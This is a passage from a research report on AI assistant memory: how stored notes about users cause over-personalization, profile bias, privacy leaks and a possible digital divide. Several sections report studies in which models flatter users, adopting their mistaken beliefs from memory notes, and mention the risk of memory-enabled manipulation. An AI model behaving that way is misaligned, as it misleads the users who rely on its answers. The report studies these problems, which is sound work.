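| Low feasibility | Suggests something impractical | Someone who wants to sleep gets fast, rhythmic music |
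| Verbose generation | Repeats itself, for instance by restating preferences | Every paragraph mentions that the user is vegetarian |

Filter bubbles and redundant information were common, while under-personalization was rare. This seems to conflict with *Know It, Act on It*, which found that models often fail to act on preferences they can recall. The results probably differ because the basic RPEval test states the preference plainly in the prompt, whereas the models in *Know It, Act on It* had to find or infer it from conversations. An assistant may therefore overuse its short notes about a user and underuse their old chats.

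Feng, Gan and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their evidence is weak, because they tested only four models and the smallest one did worst on the basic test. A larger study, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also points the other way. It tested 18 models on questions accompanied by 4 to 16 memories about the user, some of which should not affect the answer. GPT-5.2 let irrelevant memories distort its answers in only 4% of cases, the lowest rate. The median was 53%, and the worst model reached 91%. One common failure was to apply the user's characteristics to someone else.

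These rates are much higher than users should expect in practice. The researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail. They also counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. If all cases were equally likely to fail, a 53% failure rate would mean that only about 22% of individual answers were bad. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so a typical irrelevant memory causes far fewer failures than one selected to cause them.

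Filtering memories by similarity does not solve the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues eliminated the distortion from irrelevant memories with a strict enough threshold, but the models then failed to use helpful memories properly in 97% of the cases that needed them, up from 20%.

The design of the memory also matters. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests unrelated to a user's known interests and scored them on avoiding unnecessary personal references. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 78 when it retrieved passages from past conversations, and between 38 and 48 with three more elaborate memory systems. The memory software kept supplying memories even when none were relevant.

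This comparison can only show where memory makes answers worse, since a model without memory has nothing personal to mention. In a separate recall test, MemOS, one of the elaborate systems, correctly answered 78% of questions about the past, compared with 49% for simple retrieval. Memory could therefore give the same user better answers to some requests and worse answers to others.

### The claim to fix 80% of bad answers

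Feng, Gan and colleagues propose RP-Reasoner, a method that weighs several possible meanings of a request. For each meaning, the model predicts how the user would have worded the request and compares this with the actual wording. Someone who wanted rhythmic music to fall asleep to would probably have mentioned rhythm, so its absence suggests that the preference for rhythmic music doesn't apply. The method combines this comparison with how plausible each meaning is given the user's preferences.

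The researchers report that RP-Reasoner resolves about 80% of bad cases from a large, unnamed commercial assistant. It treated 83% of individual preferences correctly, and every preference correctly in 73% of cases. But a plain prompt already achieved 55% and 48% on the same measures, so the method itself added about 25 to 30 percentage points.

A simple warning did not work as well. When the prompt reminded the model to judge whether each preference applied, the share of commercial cases in which it treated every preference correctly fell to 13%. Telling an assistant to be careful with memory can evidently make it pay more attention to the notes it should ignore.

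The commercial test also included only cases in which the assistant had already gone wrong, so it can't measure how often RP-Reasoner would spoil a good answer by leaving out a useful preference. On RPEval, which includes both kinds of case, the method slightly increased under-personalization. It treated every preference correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the best alternative in the same comparison.

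### Agreement with the user's beliefs

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A model without memory can only go along with beliefs that appear in the current conversation, but *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that with memory, a belief can influence an answer without the user restating it. Someone who wrote in March that antibiotics cure colds could get a worse answer about a sore throat in September.

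Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the study that CJR described. The 38 participants, all students in the United States, each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then had five models give advice on ten personal conflicts taken from Reddit, in which Reddit users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

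| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Three of the five models became far more agreeable when given a memory profile than when given the full conversations. A model had written the profile as a summary of those same conversations. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the increase with full conversations had nothing to do with the user. Adding unrelated, computer-generated conversations raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 15 points for Llama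 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, separates these influences more cleanly. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented people and counted only unwarranted agreement, so a model could confirm a correct claim without penalty. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

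Conversations about a person's life had a smaller effect than the profile. Without a profile, about 32,000 tokens of these conversations raised unwarranted agreement by only 1.7 to 2.6 points. The same amount of unrelated science, mathematics and programming text lowered it by 1.5 points. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text raised it, so the effect seems to depend on the models and the test. In most models in both studies, however, a short description of the user increased agreement more than a long record of what the user had written.

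Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found one reason why short notes can do more harm. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked models a question that someone with this misconception would get wrong. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

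GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 5.7% of moral questions when its prompt contained the full conversation, and on 41.2% when it contained short notes from Mem0 instead. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.6% and 40.2%. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes per moral question, or about 47 tokens.

Such notes tend to record what the user claimed but omit the assistant's objection. When the assistant in the original conversation criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, the switching rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0, but from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which seems to preserve more of the assistant's side. Mem0's rate dropped much further, to 6.9%, when the user accepted the correction during the conversation.

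The harm was much smaller on scientific and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to 3.5% with Mem0. A firm factual answer may be harder to change than a moral judgement. However, the dataset behind the moral questions had excluded disputed norms, so those questions were not especially controversial.

Notes can also help when the user is right. When a model first answered wrongly and the notes contained the user's correct belief, the model switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. Memory therefore pulls answers towards the user's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are true. This may improve medical answers for a doctor who has discussed her field with an assistant and worsen them for a patient with a mistaken theory about his illness.

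### Answers that depend on the user's background

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user's background changes how well a model understands other people's emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose whether he most likely feels pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt. The correct answer is joy, regardless of the user's background.

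The researchers started with 42 such questions and removed nine because human reviewers thought the answers might reasonably vary between groups, which left 33. They wrote two profiles for each of 30 invented people, one with money, education and useful connections, and one with obstacles in the same areas. They gave these profiles to 15 models as memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

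| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models did significantly better for advantaged users, by between 1.3 and 5.2 percentage points. Five points is less than two questions out of 33. Qwen2.5 7B had the largest gap, but it did 6.9 points better for disadvantaged users. The other eight models showed no significant difference.

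For some models, having any profile mattered far more than its contents. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points with an advantaged profile and 23 with a disadvantaged one. Both kinds of user would have done much better with an assistant that knew nothing about them. Fang and colleagues read the written reasoning behind wrong answers and found that most models had given too much weight to the user's circumstances, which is the same basic error as recommending fast music for sleep.

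The researchers also tested 81 profiles that combined different ages, genders, religions and ethnicities. DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim users, while Qwen3 4B did especially well for Muslim users. On a related test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse recommendations to women and non-binary people than to men. Because the pattern varies between models, users can't easily predict whether mentioning their background will help or harm them, which makes the double bind that Wang and colleagues described harder to escape.

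### Do invented profiles exaggerate the bias?

Differences are likely to be smaller in real accounts. *The Personalization Trap* used profiles designed to contrast, such as a full professor at Stanford and an adjunct at a regional university. Each model received one of these biographies with every question, whereas real memories are mostly about preferences, projects and ways of working. When Wang and colleagues tested real accounts, recommendations differed little between Black and White users or between women and men.

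That field evidence is limited because it covered topics like dinner and films, and many of the accounts contained little or no memory. An assistant could recommend the same films to everyone and still misjudge a friend's reaction because its memory records that the user is poor.

Jain and colleagues' study partly fills the gap because it used real histories, and it confirms that sycophancy is not just a product of invented profiles. However, it found no significant link between sycophancy and users' gender or politics. With 38 participants, it could easily have missed differences as large as those Fang and colleagues report.

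There is fairly strong evidence that a profile can bias a model, but weak evidence that disadvantaged people get worse answers in everyday use. The models Fang and colleagues tested are now old, and the most recent ones may behave differently.

### Costs outside the answer

Even if memory never made an answer worse, it would still expose users to other risks. A stored summary of someone's health, debts and relationships helps the assistant, but a jealous partner who picks up an unlocked phone can read it too, with much less effort than searching through years of conversations.

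The assistant can also reveal private information in something it writes for the user. For example, a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay might mention a psychiatric diagnosis that the user would never have included. A benchmark called CIMemories tests whether models reveal stored personal details where they don't belong. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), CIMemories and *PersistBench* are the only benchmarks that directly test whether memories leak from one area of a person's life into another, so there is little evidence on how common such leaks are.

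An assistant with more information about a user could also persuade them more easily. Jain and colleagues had participants judge how well models could describe their political views after two weeks of ordinary use. GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4's were for 45%. The researchers then had the models explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes. Participants felt the explanations were closer to their own views when the model understood their politics. The difference between no understanding and very accurate understanding was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

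In this case the models adapted to the users, so the result doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. But a company could use the same knowledge to present a product or a candidate in the terms a particular person finds most convincing. Feng, Gan and colleagues warn that more precise use of memory could enable manipulation. The concern is reasonable, particularly where advertising pays for the service, but none of these experiments measured whether a longer memory makes people easier to persuade.

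An overly agreeable assistant may also make dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. That is the conclusion of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including one that followed people over time. The studies concern sycophancy in general, so memory contributes to this effect only to the extent that it makes an assistant more agreeable. Heavy users would presumably feel the effect most, because they spend the most time with the assistant.

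### One fact or a long history?

Sycophancy and profile bias can harm a user after a single disclosure. Someone who uses an assistant four times a year may mention a mistaken belief or a difficult background once, and the saved note can affect every later answer. A longer history may even reduce the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed 32,000 tokens of the same person's conversations between the profile and the question, the total increase in unwarranted agreement fell from 7 points to 3.5. A few disclosures can also mislead an assistant about a person with typical tastes, as the simple Bayesian model showed.

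The risk of using an irrelevant preference also begins with the first note and grows as more notes reach the model. If a model ignored each irrelevant preference 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would ignore all of them in 86% of answers with three such preferences but only 66% with eight. In RPEval, when the prompt contained several preferences, human judges treated all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while the models did so in only 2% to 6%.

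A user's history can also lower factual accuracy. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, found that models sometimes gave answers that matched the user's history instead of the facts. They also simulated lessons in which very small language models played students and larger ones taught them facts they didn't know. The students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had access to a user history. The comparison was between having a history and having none, so it doesn't show whether a longer history does more harm. Human students might notice more of the mistakes, so the effect on them may be smaller.

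The risk from irrelevant preferences depends on how many stored notes the model reads at a time. If the software retrieves only ten, a heavy user with thousands of notes may face no greater risk than someone with fifty. Political mirroring depends on how well the model infers the user's views, and one conversation about an election may reveal far more about those views than two weeks of questions about code.

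The risk of exposing private information depends on everything the assistant stores, including facts it never retrieves. Garimella found that about 0.7% of ChatGPT's saved notes were highly sensitive. These notes were concentrated in relatively few accounts, so the risk depends on what people discuss as well as how much they write. If the notes had been distributed at random, an account with 16 notes would have had an 11% chance of containing at least one sensitive note, and an account with 100 notes would have had a 50% chance. Each new disclosure can add to the risk of exposure long after further disclosures have stopped making the answers noticeably better.

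## Is this a new kind of digital divide?

Unequal service from assistants with memory is a digital divide only if the gap is sizeable and lasting, runs between social groups, such as those defined by income or education, and harms the people who get the worse service. It would be a divide if people on low incomes got worse advice about their tenancy rights year after year because assistants knew less about them. It would not be one if a woman got better camera advice than her sister because she had once told ChatGPT which camera she owns. Nobody has yet shown that such a divide exists. Use of assistants does vary with income and age, but it is unclear how much worse off people are when assistants know little about them.

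### Access, skills and outcomes

Researchers usually describe digital divides at three levels. *Determinants of Internet skills, uses and outcomes* (Scheerder, van Deursen and van Dijk) distinguishes access to the internet, the skills and uses people develop once they have it, and the tangible outcomes they get from it.

People who use a technology equally may not benefit from it equally. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, concluded that people of higher social status benefited more from the internet because of what they achieved with it, not because they used it more extensively. What people do online may explain part of this. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites earlier research in which more advantaged people spent more time on email and news, while less advantaged people spent more time on social media and entertainment. It is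 not yet clear whether AI use follows the same pattern.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that Italian-speaking adults had unequal access to chatbots and unequal skills. Gender, age, education and income all affected who used chatbots. Half of the users had received no training in AI, and those with training and better skills used chatbots more productively. The study did not measure outcomes, but it suggests that advantages may compound from one level of the divide to the next.

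Disclosure belongs with skills and use, because people do it with a tool they already have. An experienced user of an ordinary website gets more from the same page that everyone else sees, whereas an assistant with memory can change its answer because of what someone told it last year, even if today's request is no better than anyone else's. This isn't entirely new, since search engines and online shops have personalized results for years, but an assistant can do it across far more of a person's life. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) warned of unequal benefits before ChatGPT had memory, though it framed the problem mainly as access to the internet and to paid services.

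### Shoppers with short histories

Recommender systems offer a precedent. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) used Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014 for beauty products, groceries, and health and personal care to compare the 5% of customers with the most recorded interactions to the other 95%.

Four algorithms ranked a list of products for each customer. The list mixed 100 products the customer had never interacted with and one or more they had, which the researchers had held back. The score is 100 if the held-back products come first, and it falls the lower they rank. Active customers got better recommendations from every algorithm in every category, by 18 to 32 points.

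The largest gap came from NeuMF, a neural network, on groceries. The researchers also grouped the same customers by total spending and by the most expensive item they had bought.

| How the top 5% were chosen | Top 5% | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 68.3 | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| Total spending | 64.0 | 36.6 | 27.4 |
| Most expensive item | 51.5 | 38.1 | 13.4 |

A long history evidently mattered more than a willingness to buy expensive things. But the measure itself probably produces some of the gap, because active customers had more held-back products and so more right answers on their lists. Even a random ranking would score about 4.5 with one right answer on the list and about 7.3 with five. An algorithm that modeled both groups equally well would still score higher on active customers, and the published figures don't show how much of the gap this explains.

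*A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (2024) found a similar advantage for active users in data that included films, music and books. *Evaluating and Addressing Fairness Across User Groups in Negative Sampling* (2023) identifies imbalanced data as the main cause. Inactive users give the system less evidence about their own tastes, and the system also learns its general patterns mostly from active users.

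The gap is hard to remove. *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls equal performance across activity levels "usually impossible" in real systems. When Li and colleagues re-ranked NeuMF's grocery recommendations to make them fairer, the gap fell from 32 points to 11, mostly because recommendations got worse for active customers, who lost 18 points while everyone else gained 3. The average still rose slightly because inactive customers far outnumbered active ones.

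### Borrowers with thin files

A poor product suggestion does a shopper little harm, but lenders use credit scores to decide who can buy a home. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on their incomes, addresses and mortgages. They checked how well a widely used credit score predicted whether mortgage applicants would default.

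Because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, the researchers looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random person who defaults as riskier than a random person who doesn't. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

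AUC was 7% lower for applicants from ethnic minorities and 9% lower for those in the lowest quarter by income. One reason was thin credit files, which contain few past or current loans. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts.

More sophisticated software hardly changed the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They also tried training a separate model for each group and giving smaller groups more weight. Differences in what the files contained explained about half of the gap.

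When a credit score is noisy, a reliable borrower is hard to tell from an average one and may not get a loan. In the researchers' model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in approval rates by up to half. The disadvantage can also perpetuate itself, because people who are refused credit build up less credit history.

Credit scoring therefore meets all the conditions for a divide, although the difference in accuracy looks modest. The gap in product recommendations looks larger but usually does people little harm, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether it followed income or race. The importance of unequal knowledge depends mainly on what it is used for and who has little data on file.

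### What differs with assistants

An assistant can use one profile for many tasks. A note about a user's diet can improve a holiday plan and a hospital packing list, whereas a history of grocery purchases mostly helps to sell groceries. Someone the assistant knows nothing about could therefore get slightly worse help in many areas of life. But a history of messages about code barely improves dinner suggestions, and an assistant can mention a private fact where it doesn't belong.

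An AI assistant's default answer to a new user is also much stronger than what a shop or lender can offer a new customer. A shop with no data on a customer can do little more than recommend bestsellers, and a lender may turn down someone without a credit file. An assistant has the user's request, which often contains most of what it needs. In the tests by Su and colleagues, a strong model with no history outperformed a weaker one that had the user's history, so access to a stronger model may matter more than having a history with the assistant.

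Finally, a new ChatGPT user can write a paragraph about their job, health and family, whereas a borrower can't fill a thin credit file by writing to the credit bureau. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a newsletter that teaches busy women to write such descriptions, with a sample prompt about being a working mother with two children and a creative business.

Giving an assistant a paragraph about yourself doesn't guarantee better answers. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask her reflective questions one at a time. It saved the preference in several notes but didn't reliably follow it. Newer models follow instructions better. In later tests by Feng, Ma and Chersoni, Gemini did far better with preferences that users stated directly than with those they mentioned in passing. This suggests that a good paragraph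 can make up for many passing remarks, but no known study has measured how much such a paragraph narrows the gap between heavy and occasional users. People also have to know which facts are worth including, so those with fewer skills may benefit less.

### A divide that feeds itself

One view is that small early differences will grow. People who get useful answers come back, reveal more about themselves and get better answers, while people who get generic answers give up before the assistant has much information about them. If richer and better-educated people start earlier, this loop could give them a lasting advantage.

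Anthropic suggests that the benefits of early adoption "may be self-reinforcing" if people learn to use AI well through practice. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) goes further and describes "a skills gap hardening into a class gap". Its evidence is Anthropic's finding that long-standing Claude users succeed more often, though it notes that this could reflect who signed up first. In July, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) added that frontier users have not only more practice but also better tools and earlier access. OpenAI then had just over 50 million paying subscribers, about 6% of its weekly users.

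These arguments are mostly about skill, which people can take with them to another assistant. Memory would add a separate loop within each account.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows mathematically how a loop between use and service can make a fair system unfair. In one example, half of the users want the answer −1 and half want +1. The system gives everyone the average of what its current users want. While the groups are equal in size, the average is 0 and each group has a squared error of 1. In each round, about 37% of users stay, and equal numbers of newcomers join each group.

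Suppose a few extra people who want +1 happen to stay. The average moves slightly towards +1, so more of that group return because their error falls, while more of the other group leave because theirs rises. With these numbers, each round makes a small imbalance about 10% larger, although nobody designed the system to favour either group.

This loop requires a shared system that learns from whoever is still using it. It could affect assistants if companies train their models on users' conversations. The loop within a single account is less harmful to others, since one person's long history doesn't have to make anyone else's answers worse.

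There is little evidence that better service makes people use an assistant more. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used an AI companion with memory for two weeks. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, but they didn't use it more often. Their opening messages also got 3.4% shorter each day, which would make them about a third shorter by the end. People may have had less to explain once the companion had information about them, but a loop in which better answers lead to more disclosure depends on people revealing more.

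Two weeks is short, and people in a study may keep to a routine. Memory could also attract people without improving the advice. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for stress management, participants whose chatbot remembered data from their wearable devices tended to feel more understood, but they didn't tend to rate its recommendations as better. Neither difference was statistically significant.

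A company could test whether better service drives use by giving better memory to randomly chosen users. If after a year they were using the assistant no more than other users and had revealed no more to it, the case for a cumulative divide would be much weaker.

### A gap that closes

The opposite view is that today's differences are an early stage. Free users have waited less time for some recent features than for background synthesis, and the cost of providing memory has fallen sharply. Diminishing returns also favour people who start late. Suppose, in the earlier model of taste for spicy food, that a heavy user always makes ten times as many disclosures as an occasional user. The difference in their average error is 0.51 when they have made ten and one disclosures, 0.25 at 100 and ten, and 0.09 at 360 and 36, so the gap in service shrinks even as the gap in the number of disclosures grows.

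Data on who uses AI give this view some support. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared the education gap in generative AI use in 2025 with the gap in internet use in the year when the internet was about equally common in the same country. In Spain, 51% of people with high education and 20% of those with low education used generative AI, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap for the internet was 56 points in 2003, when its use was at a similar level. Across 16 European countries, the median gap was 29 points for generative AI and 56 for the internet.

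This comparison probably makes the change look too large. The low-education group includes teenagers still at school, who use AI a lot. When Watanabe took countries' mix of education into account, the AI gap was only about 10 points smaller than the internet gap, and he could make that comparison in only seven or eight countries. The main analysis also excludes most countries where the internet spread early. It counts anyone who used generative AI in the previous three months as a user, so it doesn't measure whether users got equally good answers.

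Gaps in the use of Claude are narrowing among US states but widening among countries. Anthropic estimated in March 2026 that use per person would be roughly equal across US states in five to nine years, up from its previous estimate of two to five years. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of the total from 45% to 48%.

Histories are also becoming easier to move. In March 2026 Google released a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini, and Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes a common protocol for portable personal memory. These help people who already have a history with an assistant, but not people who have none.

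Gaps in technology don't always close without help. Axios notes that by 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms, and connecting the remaining farms took years of federal loans. Companies may also keep releasing new features to subscribers first, so that a new gap opens as each old one closes. The optimistic view would be wrong if, several years from now, free users had everything subscribers have today but still got clearly worse answers than subscribers.

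### A divide that runs the other way

The people an assistant has the most information about may be the ones at a disadvantage, because the risk of that information being exposed keeps growing after the answers have stopped improving much.

In the same simple model, this could turn an advantage into a loss. Suppose each disclosure does the same privacy harm, equal to 1% of the error in the default answer. The user does best to stop after about 16 disclosures, when the assistant has removed 80% of the error and the privacy harm totals 16%. After 100, the assistant has removed 96% of the error, but the harm has reached 100%, so the user is slightly worse off than someone the assistant knows nothing about. The 1% is invented, and disclosing many facts about a person's work or hobbies would do much less harm.

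Gaertner argues that assistants help users and collect their data in the same exchange, so better help gives a company more data to collect. *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* expects commercial incentives to give assistants an "insatiable appetite" for private data. According to ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), critics also fear manipulation and too much power in the hands of large technology companies. CJR raises the concern that memory could insulate users from the truth.

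This kind of divide could hurt poorer people even if assistants held the most information about them. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or easily see a doctor has more reason to tell an assistant about an eviction or an illness. If they use a free plan with advertising, they may reveal the most on the plan where the provider has the strongest incentive to use that information commercially. A richer person could discuss the same problem with a professional who has a duty of confidentiality.

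A reversed divide is plausible, but the case for it rests mostly on predicted harms that researchers have not measured in ordinary use. Some of the known harms to answer quality also affect occasional users. That case would be weak if, over several years, people with long personal histories stored in an assistant had no more leaks, regretted purchases or mistaken beliefs than similar people who used the same assistant just as much with memory off.

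## What would equal service require, and how could it be reached?

Equal service could mean that an assistant is equally accurate for everyone, improves everyone's answers by the same amount, gives everyone the same chance to have it learn about them, or gives everyone at least a minimum standard of service. No assistant can meet all four standards, because they conflict. The most defensible combination is to guarantee everyone the minimum and an equal chance at better service. Companies could move towards both with measures that mostly exist already, but each leaves some people out.

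### Four standards

Equal accuracy would mean that the assistant's answers fit every user's interests equally well, however much it knew about them. A person's interests can differ from their preferences. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that adapting to preferences, especially inferred ones, doesn't necessarily produce results the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who keeps asking for betting tips may not be well served by an assistant that gets better at providing them.

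Equal personalization gain would require each user's answers to improve by the same amount over the default answer. Equal opportunity to be known would let everyone tell the assistant about themselves with similar effort and risk, and the assistant would make equally good use of what they said. People who used this opportunity could still get better answers than people who didn't. A guaranteed minimum would set a quality level that everyone's answers must meet, whatever they have disclosed, and allow differences above it.

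Two users from the earlier model of taste for spicy food show how these standards conflict. The typical user has exactly average taste and has disclosed nothing. The unusual user is two units from the average, and her four disclosures have reduced her error from 4 to 1.25. The table sets the minimum at an error of 1, the average error of the default answer across the population.

| Standard | Typical user, no disclosures | Unusual user, four disclosures | Is it met? |
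|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Error of 0 | Error of 1.25 | No, the typical user is better off |
| Equal personalization gain | Gain of 0 | Gain of 2.75 | No, the unusual user gains more |
| Equal opportunity to be known | Disclosed nothing | Disclosed four times | Depends on why |
| Error of at most 1 | Yes | No | No, the unusual user falls short |

The unusual user is worse off by the first standard but better off by the second. The typical user can't gain anything, because his default answer is already perfect. Kirk and colleagues compare this to an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit someone of average build well without a tailor. The only way to equalize the gains would be to deny the unusual user personalization, which would raise her error back to 4. Equal gain is therefore a poor standard of fairness, though comparing gains can help find faults. If two equally unusual people disclose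 the same things and one gains much less, the assistant is probably using their information differently.

Equal accuracy is a better goal, but the unusual user can't reach it by disclosing more. She would need 20 disclosures to reduce her error to 0.25 and about 400 to reduce it to 0.01, and her error would never reach 0. A company could close the gap immediately by giving the typical user worse answers, but that would help nobody.

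### Equal disclosure and unequal service

If the typical user also made four disclosures, his error would rise to 0.25, but hers would still be five times as large, at 1.25. To match him, she would have to make 20 disclosures, five times as many as he did.

Kirk and colleagues warn that the work of adapting an assistant may fall mainly on minority communities, because the defaults suit them less well. This work can also hide the problem. Bergman, Shelby and Gabriel, in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), describe a study in which speakers of African American English changed how they spoke so that voice assistants would understand them. Such changes make it harder for developers to notice that the product fails with these speakers' normal speech. Similarly, a company that measures only user satisfaction may not notice how much some users had to explain first.

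### Where to set a minimum

The unusual user's error would fall below 1 with her sixth disclosure. Someone three units from the average would need ten. If the limit were 1.5, both users in the table would already pass, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal, and it should depend on the stakes. A curry that is too mild does no harm, but a recipe with an ingredient the user is allergic to could kill them.

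Bergman and colleagues distinguish between people who have no access to an assistant, people who have inferior access to a good one, and people who can use only an assistant that harms them. They count slower or more limited free versions as inferior access. A minimum standard of service should rule out harmful answers before anyone tries to even out small differences between plans.

It is less clear who would enforce equal service. *Personalisation within bounds*, an earlier version of the paper by Kirk and colleagues, proposes three tiers of rules. In the first, the model's provider blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. In the second, the company behind the model or the app adds its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on a contentious subject. In the third, users set their preferences within those limits. No tier may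 override the one above it.

The first tier contains only prohibitions, so a minimum quality of service would be a voluntary rule in the second tier unless lawmakers added requirements to the first. Lawmakers would also need a way to measure service quality. A company could report how well its answers suit the worst-served tenth of its users rather than average satisfaction, because a good average can hide a badly served minority.

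### Is a gap fair if people choose it?

Memory is optional in the main assistants. Someone who turns it off gives up some convenience for privacy, much as a shopper without a loyalty card gives up discounts. If people make this choice knowingly, the gap in service may be no more unfair than the gap in discounts.

This argument is convincing for some users. A lawyer who keeps her clients' affairs out of ChatGPT knows what she is giving up, and she can type in a relevant detail when she needs to. But the argument assumes that people know they have a choice, have a workable alternative and face similar risks.

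In the study by Wang and colleagues, most ChatGPT users had never heard of the list of saved memories. ChatGPT now builds a memory about users in the background, so people who do not know about the feature are less likely to go without a memory and more likely to have a faulty one that they never correct.

Even people who know about memory may not know what they lose without it. Bergman and colleagues point out that users can't detect some failures. For example, a job applicant who used a faulty assistant can't tell whether it is the reason they weren't hired. Similarly, a user who gets a default answer never sees the better one the assistant would have given if it had known more, so it is hard to say they accepted the difference.

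Users also face different risks when they disclose information. In the earlier example of privacy harm, an ordinary user did best to stop after 16 disclosures, with an average error of 0.2. If each disclosure does ten times as much harm to a woman because her violent partner checks her phone, she does best to stop after two, with an average error of 0.67. Both users have the same settings and choose sensibly, but her error is more than three times as large because of her partner. That gap is unfair even though it results from her own choice. The double bind adds another risk, since people who mention their race or gender may get stereotyped answers.

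People who can't pay can't choose whether to use the features reserved for subscribers. Someone on ChatGPT's free plan may be willing to let ChatGPT learn from their Gmail, but the plan doesn't include that feature.

Refusing may also become harder. Bergman and colleagues expect that if governments and companies build their services around assistants, people who want to take part in society may no longer realistically be able to opt out. Their example is the United States border, where in 2023 migrants who didn't use an official phone app faced a higher bar for claiming asylum. Most people can still do without an assistant, so the argument from choice is stronger now than it would be in that case.

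Even a free and informed choice to turn memory off wouldn't justify every consequence. Bergman and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in 1999 that equality is about people being able to live together as equals. She objected to theories that deny people help because their own choices caused their difficulties. On her view, a person who has turned memory off still has a claim to sound advice about an eviction. This is a reason not to make the guaranteed minimum depend on how much users disclose.

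### What people who refuse can expect

Users can legitimately choose not to disclose facts about themselves, but no system can fully make up for the missing information. If the unusual user had not disclosed her taste, her error would be 4, and the assistant could reduce it only by guessing from something else, such as her name or where she lives. She may object to that even more than to being asked.

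Typical users lose nothing when they refuse to let an assistant remember them, but people who differ from the average user give up a lot, and no privacy setting changes that.

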